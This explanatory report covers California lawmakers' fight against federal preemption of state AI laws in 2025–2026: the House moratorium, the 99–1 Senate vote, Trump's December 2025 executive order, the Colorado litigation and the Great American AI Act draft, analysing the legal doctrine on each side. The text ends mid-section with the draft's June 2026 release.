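# California legislators and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

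## Federal preemption and the California lawmakers who opposed it

Since May 2025, members of the California Legislature have opposed a series of federal attempts to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The first was a ten-year ban on enforcement, which the US House of Representatives passed that month as part of a budget bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, led 35 state legislators in a letter against it, and the Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and during 2026 the White House and members of both parties in Congress proposed new plans to override those laws.

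The executive order and the bills are usually all called preemption, which is a little misleading. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, and the bills would displace state laws in such different ways that a good objection to one may not apply to another.

### How federal law displaces state law

American states have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents without a specific grant of authority. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of them, the power over commerce between the states, reaches most of the economy, so federal and state laws constantly overlap. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which judges must apply even when a state's own laws conflict with it. When valid federal law displaces state law under that clause, it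 is called preemption.

Federal law can preempt state law expressly or by implication, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service. Congress preempts expressly when it writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Without such a clause, a court can still find that a statute preempts state law when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate (nuclear safety is an example), when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do.

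Either way, the court has to work out what Congress intended, mainly from the words of the statute. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". But it has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply to statutes with an express preemption clause. States therefore can't rely on it. Small differences in wording, such as whether a clause covers "developing" AI or "using" it, could decide which state laws survive.

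### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a set of minimum rules that states may exceed. Duke University (2022) defines it as express preemption combined with a savings clause that protects stricter state requirements from preemption. The Clean Water Act, for example, displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one and leaves stronger ones in place, according to ChangeLab Solutions (2025).

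A federal ceiling forbids states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Car safety is a classic example. Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical to it.

A federal law that preempts state laws can still set strict rules. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how food manufacturers in the late 1980s faced many state bills on nutrition labels and asked Congress for one national rule. Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. But in 2014 Vermont enacted a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Barack Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. When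 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver for its own rules.

How much a state loses under a federal ceiling depends on how strict the federal rule is and whether the state can get an exemption. Even under a strict rule, the state legislature loses the power to respond when the technology changes, which is probably a bigger loss with AI than with food labels.

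### A moratorium

The House's 2025 proposal was a moratorium, a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period. It included no federal rules to take their place, so it set neither a floor nor a ceiling for regulation. Bullock (2025) concludes in *AI Federalism*, an essay for the legal research group LawAI, that the proposal would have virtually eliminated state regulation aimed at AI "and replaced it with nothing".

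Congress has used preemption to deregulate before, as Bullock acknowledges. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting federal regulation of the same things. But states kept setting rules for damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The moratorium would have covered nearly every state law directed at AI, when people understood AI far less well than they understood airliners in 1978. Bullock objects more to that breadth than to deregulation itself.

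The moratorium may also have been unconstitutional. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order states to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court as holding that Congress can bar state laws in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. On that reading, a moratorium without such a scheme looks vulnerable. However, the Court has accepted the airline statute on the view that it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares, and a defender of the moratorium could try to argue that it gave AI companies a similar right. No court has had to decide the question because the moratorium never became law.

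### Lawsuits and grant conditions

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a statute. Three weeks before Trump signed the December 2025 order, Bullock (2025) analyzed a leaked draft in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* and pointed out that a president generally cannot preempt state laws alone. KQED reported in *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) that only Congress can override state laws, but a federal agency can also preempt them by regulation if Congress has given it the authority.

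A president can make state AI laws harder to keep, for example by suing. The order gave several agencies tasks due by 11 March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the deadline, setting up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January to challenge state AI laws in court. The order adds no new grounds for striking down a state law, so the task force must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The law stays in force until a judge rules. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the administration's likely legal theories may meet significant obstacles.

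The draft order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration disliked. The money would come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program for high-speed internet. The threat applied to the part of BEAD that doesn't pay for building networks, which may exceed $21 billion. Bullock thought the funding threat had more potential than anything else in the draft to affect state legislation. Even a state that would eventually win in court might not want to wait years for its grant.

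The threat of losing broadband money does not affect all states equally, however. During the fight over the moratorium, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, observed that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to pass it up. If they are right, California, which has the most AI laws, was among the states least exposed to this kind of pressure, though that would not protect it from an act of Congress.

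### The committee and the lawmakers

California's legislature consists of an 80-member Assembly and a 40-member Senate. A bill has to get through committees in each house before it reaches the floor, pass both houses, and then get past the governor. In the Assembly, AI bills usually go to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which can approve a bill, press its author for amendments or let it die.

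The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee handles far more than AI. Its *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists 90 bills and one resolution for that year. Twenty of the bills were about AI, and most of the rest dealt with privacy or consumer protection. The committee heard 83 of the 90 bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed 35 of those into law. The committee also receives Senate bills once the Senate has passed them. Its *Agenda* (2026) for 16 June 2026, for example, included a Senate bill on toys with companion chatbots, along with bills on child influencers and digital replicas.

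Eleven of the fifteen members are Democrats and four are Republicans, and the vice-chair in 2026, Alexandra Macedo, is a Republican.

Bauer-Kahan represents suburbs east of San Francisco Bay. The Markup's *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None* describes her as one of the legislature's most powerful regulators of technology because of her position as chair. She also writes AI bills, and the committee's summary lists six of hers for 2025. When she reintroduced one of them early that year, before the House had passed a moratorium, she argued that Trump's hostility to AI regulation had changed the position of the states, saying, "It is on us more."

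Three Democrats in the state Senate wrote other bills that federal preemption could affect. Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 53, on the most capable AI models ("SB" bills begin in the Senate and "AB" bills in the Assembly). Jerry McNerney, a former member of the US House of Representatives, wrote SB 7, on automated decision systems in employment. Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, on companion chatbots. He is easily confused with Alex Padilla, a California Democrat in the US Senate, who could vote on the moratorium, while Steve Padilla could only campaign against it.

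### What California stood to lose

California has passed 42 laws regulating AI in the last decade, more than any other state, according to a count by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that KQED reported in December 2025. Stanford published the count before Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243, so it was already too low when KQED cited it. It also counts large and small laws equally. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, covering matters such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising, and that many of the others placed little or no burden on companies.

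Four measures matter most for the argument over preemption:

- SB 53 (2025) requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- SB 243 (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- AB 2013 (2024) requires AI developers to post summaries of the data on which they trained their models.
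- AB 1018, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that had not become law by the end of 2025, would require developers to test automated systems before anyone uses them for consequential decisions about people, such as hiring or housing, and would give those people notice and a right to appeal.

The moratorium would have made nearly all of this unenforceable. It would also have applied to SB 53 and SB 243, which were not yet law in May 2025, because it covered any state AI law enacted during its ten years.

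The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, is narrower and would preempt only some of these measures. It would bar state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but allow those on deployment and use. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. SB 243 would presumably survive, since it regulates a product already in use. AB 1018 is harder to classify because it imposes duties on both the companies that build decision systems and those that use them.

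The draft would make SB 53's main requirements national and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Trahan's office prefers to call this "federalizing" the law, but Roll Call noted in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Congress chose the same arrangement for nutrition labels. California would keep protections close to those it had written but would be unable to strengthen them for at least three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accurately called the result a federal ceiling.

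### The federal attempts in order

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets the Senate's vote of 1 July 2025 as a clear rejection of the moratorium, but also sees persistent pressure in the debate to centralize authority over AI. Congress had enacted none of the bills by late September 2026 and looked unlikely to act on AI safety before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

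- May to July 2025: the House passed the moratorium in a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.
- November to December 2025: Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws, in a legislative framework that drew the complaints reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).
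- 4 June 2026: Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let Washington block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

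## The May 2025 letter against a ten-year moratorium

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, put it into section 43201(c) of the budget bill, and the committee approved the bill in a 30–24 party-line vote on 14 May 2025, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Under the proposal, no state or local government would have been able to "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years.

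On 20 May, Bauer-Kahan and 34 other members of the California Legislature (2025) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic minority leader Hakeem Jeffries, copying all 52 of California's House members. Thirty of the signers sat in the Assembly and five in the state Senate, including Wiener and McNerney. They called the moratorium "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". In her office's press release, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, Bauer-Kahan said this was not a partisan issue, though only three of the signers were Republicans and the other 32 were Democrats, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

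### How much the ban covered

The signers' first objection was to the bill's definition of AI, which came from a 2020 federal statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This includes spell-check, spam filters and robot vacuums, as well as deepfake pornography and chatbots that pose as companions. The bill defined automated decision systems even more broadly, to include statistical modeling and data analytics that used no AI, if the resulting score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision.

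Supporters of the moratorium accepted that its definitions were broad but denied that the ban itself was broad. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, argue that it targeted only laws that single out AI. States could still apply their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products, because the bill exempted requirements that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions.

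The text that went to the House floor makes this hard to rely on. In that version, recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), the word "and" joins the conditions of the exception, so a law had to treat AI like comparable systems and also have the main purpose of helping people deploy AI or streamlining procedures for adopting it. An ordinary consumer protection law doesn't have that purpose, so it would have survived only if a court decided that it did not regulate AI, which is plausible but far from certain. Frazier and Thierer also advise states to replace laws on AI discrimination in lending with rules for all automated decision systems, but the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name.

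State lawmakers also disagreed about which state laws would survive. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the privacy association IAPP that the law's rules on profiling would probably be preempted even though they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, thought state privacy laws would survive. The signers were therefore right that the ban was broad, but spam filters were a distraction from the more serious problem that it was unclear which existing laws the ban would reach.

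### The harms

The letter lists harms that states would no longer be able to address. In February 2024, deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. In another case, a child died by suicide after a chatbot playing his girlfriend repeatedly urged him to "come home" to her.

The deepfake example soon became much weaker. House Republicans added an exception for provisions that carry a criminal penalty, and California had already made it a crime to use AI to generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Trump had also just signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sharing such images.

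But the exception left states little room to regulate chatbots, which they mostly want to do through civil duties, such as requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. If general laws survived, a family could still have sued a chatbot company over a defective product, but only after someone was harmed. In June, California's House Democrats made a broader objection in a letter reproduced in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). They asked why Congress should push states toward criminal penalties when a fine or a court order would fit the problem better.

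### Regulation and American leadership

The signers also rejected the idea that American AI companies need an unregulated market to stay ahead. They pointed to space exploration and pharmaceuticals, two heavily regulated industries that the United States leads, and credited the regulation with that lead.

The federal government writes most of the rules for rockets and drugs, so these examples show that companies can do well under a strict national regulator. They are weak evidence about how companies do under laws from fifty state legislatures. California is better evidence, since it has more AI laws than any other state and is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by the letter's count. But 22 of the 42 laws in Stanford's count were from 2024, too recent to have had much effect. Companies also often can't escape state laws by moving away, because many of those laws apply to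 any company that serves Californians.

Supporters of the moratorium mostly offered predictions. Google called it "an important first step" toward protecting national security and American leadership in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, told the committee that a patchwork of state rules "is the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI".

Frazier and Thierer make a more serious argument from the history of the internet. In the 1990s Congress barred states from blocking competition in telecommunications and from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. It did not replace the state taxes with a new tax regime, and the American internet industry flourished. This is probably the best precedent for the moratorium. But the tax ban was narrow, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, while the moratorium could have reached every area where states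 traditionally protect their residents.

### The argument from *Murphy*

The letter's constitutional argument relies on *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a Supreme Court case about sports betting. A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports gambling but did not make sports gambling a federal crime. When New Jersey repealed parts of its own ban, the sports leagues sued. The Court held that the statute violated the anti-commandeering rule because it gave a direct order to state legislatures.

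The signers argued that the moratorium was the same kind of order. They accepted that Congress could preempt state AI laws by regulating the companies that develop and use AI, but said the moratorium would "coerce states into inaction without a federal alternative".

Defenders of the betting statute had told the Court that it was ordinary preemption. In rejecting that claim, the Court set out two requirements for a valid preemption provision:

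- It must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress.
- The best reading of it must be that it regulates private actors, by restricting what they do or by giving them rights.

The moratorium would probably have met the first requirement, since Congress has power over interstate commerce and the House text covered AI "entered into interstate commerce". The dispute is over the second. The betting statute failed because it gave nobody a federal right to run a betting business and, in the provision at issue, restricted no private conduct. The Court contrasted it with the Airline Deregulation Act, which also forbids states to "enact or enforce" certain laws, but the Court focused on the federal right that act gave airlines rather than on its phrasing.

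In *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay on a Yale law journal's blog, Riggs argues that a preemption clause can create a right not to be subject to state laws of a particular kind. The airline act frees airlines from state laws about fares and routes, though other state laws, such as those against prostitution, still limit the services they can offer. On this view, freeing companies from state laws about AI would give them enough of a right for a moratorium to preempt those laws.

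Riggs also denies that Congress must adopt its own regulations before it can preempt state laws. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of federal regulations. Courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Riggs argues that if the Constitution alone can invalidate state laws, Congress can surely do so by statute. Riggs still considers broad preemption without federal standards bad policy.

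Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) replies on the letter's side that the airline act was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, whereas AI had none, and that the moratorium's text does not mention private conduct. If a ban on state action counted as preemption merely because companies benefit from it, there would be no difference between preempting states and commanding them.

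This worry seems overstated. The betting statute in *Murphy* would fail on Riggs's reading too, because it made states keep their prohibitions and freed no one to take bets. The moratorium would have freed companies from legal duties, so it looks more like the airline act than the betting statute. It also would have barred only enforcement, so legislators could still have voted for AI laws. Other lawyers shared the signers' doubts. The journalist Jedidiah Bracy quoted Omer Tene as seeing a "tension" with *Murphy*, and Hung thinks the provision strained the limits of permissible preemption. But the question was open enough that "likely unconstitutional" was too strong.

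The letter also uses its legal sources carelessly. It quotes Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Murphy* as stating that Congress cannot direct states "either to enact or to refrain from enacting" a regulation, but those words come from a passage about what earlier cases had not involved. The mistake is harmless because Alito states the rule elsewhere in the opinion.

A footnote contains a worse error. It cites *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about drug labels, as "holding" that only a substantive federal law can preempt state law. The cited page is from a separate opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, so it is not a holding of the Court. Five pages later, Thomas gives the example of a federal law that conflicts with state law because it gives someone a right to do what the state prohibits, which helps the moratorium's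 supporters.

Winning this argument might not have protected the states for long. Riggs suggests that Congress could make the private right explicit by declaring everyone immune from civil liability under new state AI laws. Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, as long as it does not coerce the states, and the Senate had turned the moratorium into a grant condition by the time it voted.

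### The patchwork

The signers conceded that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable. They wanted targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI, with states serving as laboratories for new rules "in the meantime". They did not say whether the federal law should be a floor or a ceiling, so some of them could have accepted a strict federal ceiling without contradicting the letter. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, told IAPP that there should be a high floor.

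Obernolte argued for acting against the patchwork of state laws immediately. The budget bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its systems with AI, and he called it "nonsensical" to spend this money while letting "1,000 different pending bills" in state legislatures become law. His number roughly matches Frazier and Thierer's count of more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, though The Markup cites a tracker that found nearly 600. But most bills die, and states passed only a little over 130 AI laws in all of 2024. Federal agencies were also a poor example because the Supremacy Clause already stops states from regulating them, as California's House Democrats pointed out.

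The argument is stronger for small companies. Frazier and Thierer describe bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. A large company can pay to comply with several such laws, but a startup may not be able to.

How bad the patchwork would get depends on whether state laws converge. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said that differing state privacy laws had become "manageable" because they share concepts, but doubted that AI laws would converge as much. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and six state attorneys general drew the opposite conclusion from the same privacy laws, writing that concerns about a patchwork are "overstated" because states copy from and consult one another. No state had yet enacted a law on the most capable AI models, so neither side had much evidence about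 the laws that worried Rossen most.

Obernolte said of the moratorium, "No one wants this to go on for ten years," and he urged Congress to write a national framework. But the moratorium set no deadline for Congress and would not have ended early if Congress failed to act. It might also have made a framework less likely. Food manufacturers asked Congress for national nutrition labels because they faced many state labeling requirements, and AI companies protected by a moratorium would have had less reason to ask for national rules.

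### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The House passed the budget bill by a single vote on 22 May, two days after the date of the letter. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which let the Senate pass the bill by simple majority. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions that have no real effect on the budget, unless 60 senators waive the rule.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve this by making the ban a condition of federal broadband money. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to BEAD grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked Cruz's committee to make clear that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, not the whole program, Pluribus News reported in *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. The Center for American Progress argued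 that the revised text probably still put the whole program at risk. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) also identified the moratorium's effect on existing grants as a problem under the rule.

Cruz then agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of the $500 million (The Markup, 2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed striking the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to do so early on 1 July (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium (Insurance Journal, 2025). Trump signed the rest of the bill on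 4 July.

The vote count understates support for the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to strike it after the deal with Blackburn collapsed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove it, only four Republicans had to join them. Once the moratorium was going to lose, its other supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. The vote also did not settle whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. In a statement to MeriTalk, Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation" to protect children and privacy online.

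### Whether the letters changed votes

Forty attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah, wrote to Congress in mid-May, before the California legislators did. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from both parties sent a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation had organized. California's House Democrats wrote to the Senate's leaders two days later, and the California privacy agency and its six attorneys general followed on 23 June. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also wrote to oppose the moratorium, according to PBS.

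State opposition as a whole probably mattered. News From The States (2025) described the moratorium as steadily losing support among state and federal lawmakers. But the main accounts of the vote do not credit any single letter with changing a senator's mind, and the California letter is unlikely to have done so. Its signers had addressed it to House leaders, and the House passed the moratorium anyway. Most of the signers were Democrats, who had little influence over Republican senators.

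The letter from California's House Democrats shows the clearest influence of the legislators' letter. It repeats the figure of 32 leading AI companies and describes California's laws on training data, medical communications and digital replicas in almost the same words. The legislators had apparently given some material to their allies in Washington, who already opposed the budget bill.

Axios (2025) gives a more convincing explanation, which is that some Republicans thought their own states' AI laws were valuable and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. The National Law Review reported Blackburn's early objection that the moratorium would stop Tennessee from enforcing its law against unauthorized AI copies of artists' voices and images. When she dropped the deal with Cruz, she said it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Republican state lawmakers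 had been making similar points, including Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, who warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI. Sanders, who supported the rest of the budget bill, defended an Arkansas law against deepfake pornography.

Cruz did blame one Californian, Governor Newsom. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he listed Newsom among those who "hated the moratorium", along with China and the leader of a teachers' union. He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it, so his list is better evidence of whom he wanted to blame than of who defeated the moratorium.

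## Responses to the executive order and the federal bills that followed

After losing the Senate vote in July 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. In a letter of 21 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta urged the leaders of both parties to leave AI out of the bill (California Attorney General, 2025). Bonta wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling"; the signers of the May letter had left that question open. The attempt failed in early December, according to The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation*, and Trump signed the December 2025 order the following week.

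### How the order works

In the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave these instructions:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
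- Commerce also had 90 days to issue a notice making the listed states ineligible for BEAD money that doesn't pay for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state with an objectionable law might then have to promise not to enforce it for as long as the grant lasted.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws on AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of Commerce's list.
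- Two White House advisers were to draft a federal statute preempting state AI laws that conflict with the policy.

The broadband penalty and the FCC's work both depend on Commerce's list, but the task force can sue without it.

The Markup reported that California had up to $1.8 billion in BEAD funding at stake, but the state probably stood to lose much less. Much of the money was already assigned to projects that would connect more than 300,000 people, and the order's penalty covers only money that doesn't pay for construction.

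The order also exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the proposed statute. Section 8 lists these as areas the White House advisers may not propose to preempt. Section 3, on lawsuits, has no such exemption. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's 9 January memo creating the task force, has none either.

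The exemptions do not cover the whole order, which was easy to miss. KQED reported them as if they did, and state senator Josh Becker, a co-author of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, wondered publicly whether the order affected it. The order's text allows the task force to sue over SB 243, although the administration would have trouble explaining why it was challenging the kind of law it had promised to spare.

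### Reactions in California

Government Technology's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order* quotes Bauer-Kahan calling the order "legally dubious and morally indefensible". In a statement to KQED, she called it a "dangerous attack" on the states' constitutional authority and listed harms she said were already happening, including AI "nudification" apps and discrimination in housing and lending.

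Her legal criticism fits some parts of the order better than others. The federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law, so a task force that does so is constitutional. The broadband penalty is more doubtful because Congress created the BEAD broadband program, and five months before the order the Senate had voted 99–1 against tying federal broadband money to state AI laws.

Wiener led a group of 20 California lawmakers who wrote to members of Congress on 11 December, before Trump signed the order. They asked Congress to resist preemption and offered to help write federal AI legislation through "a partnership that respects state authority". Government Technology reports that the whole group threatened to sue, but the threat it quotes came from Wiener, who promised to see the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

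Bonta, who would normally bring such a case for the state, was more careful. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he told reporters the day after the signing, adding that sometimes an order itself is enough and sometimes the time to sue comes later. He was willing to sue the Trump administration, and his office had already done so 49 times that year. Wiener's threat also depended on the administration trying to enforce the order, so the two differed mostly in tone.

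McNerney seemed the least worried. He said he had heard complaints about a patchwork of state rules before, conceded that differing rules burden companies, and planned a bill to set voluntary standards for AI companies.

Some Republican governors also kept pursuing state AI laws. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reported that Ron DeSantis of Florida was preparing an AI bill of rights, with parental controls and limits on the use of a person's likeness.

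### The case for the order

In the order, the White House made three complaints about state AI laws. It said that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups. It said that some state laws push ideology into AI models, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it claimed may force models to produce false results. It also said that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

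Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm that has spent heavily on lobbying, welcomed the order. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said that it "creates space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job". But companies still had to obey every state law until a judge struck it down.

The firm had already made a more careful legal case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders. The paper relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. It also argues that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

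This argument is stronger against SB 53 than against SB 243. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so California's rules for building it affect everyone, whereas a company can limit a chatbot warning to users in California. But if the argument is right, companies can make it in court without an executive order.

### Commerce's list and the Colorado case

Accounts conflict on whether Commerce published its list. AI Law Wiki's *Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* dates the list to 11 March 2026 and names SB 53 and AB 2013 among the "onerous" laws. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that agencies had missed the order's deadlines. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that Commerce had published neither the list nor the BEAD notice.

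The wiki is probably wrong. The date it gives is the day the list was due, which suggests that somebody recorded a scheduled event as though it had happened. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's preemption attempts from 29 November, doesn't mention a list either. Commerce therefore appears not to have named SB 53, AB 2013 or any other law, and until it names one, the broadband penalty can't apply to any state.

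The Justice Department also appears not to have sued California over an AI law. Broadband Breakfast mentions only the Colorado litigation, which began on 9 April 2026 when Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

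The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and did not argue that federal law preempted Colorado's. The Colorado law required AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but it exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The department alleged that both the duty and the exemption were unconstitutional.

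No court decided whether that was right. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had amended the law before, so they were not the only cause. For California, the case is still a warning that a state can weaken its law during a federal lawsuit even if no judge has ruled.

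On 1 July the FTC put forward a different legal theory. It asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out an agency's view of the law, so a court would still have to agree before a state law was preempted.

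### The March framework

The White House published four pages of recommendations for a statute on 20 March 2026. Axios described them as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalizing developers when others use their models to break the law.

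The technology industry praised the plan, but lawmakers in states with strong AI laws objected that it would stop them from enforcing rules on safety and discrimination, Bloomberg Government reported. Republican states had passed AI laws too, so the conflict did not split neatly along party lines.

The framework's exemption for child-safety laws also looks narrower than the one in the December 2025 order. The order directed White House advisers to exempt state AI laws "relating to" child safety. The framework would exempt "generally applicable" child-protection laws, such as those against sexual abuse material. SB 243 applies specifically to companion chatbots, so under a literal reading of the framework it might lose the protection that the order seemed to offer.

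Tennessee Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, drafted a different bill that would preserve generally applicable state laws. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told IAPP that she did not expect the bill to affect state work on AI bias and automated decisions (IAPP, *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*).

### The Great American AI Act and the 203 legislators

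Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. When they released their draft on 4 June, Obernolte argued that a clear federal framework would promote innovation and protect Americans, and Trahan said the threats from AI were "growing by the day".

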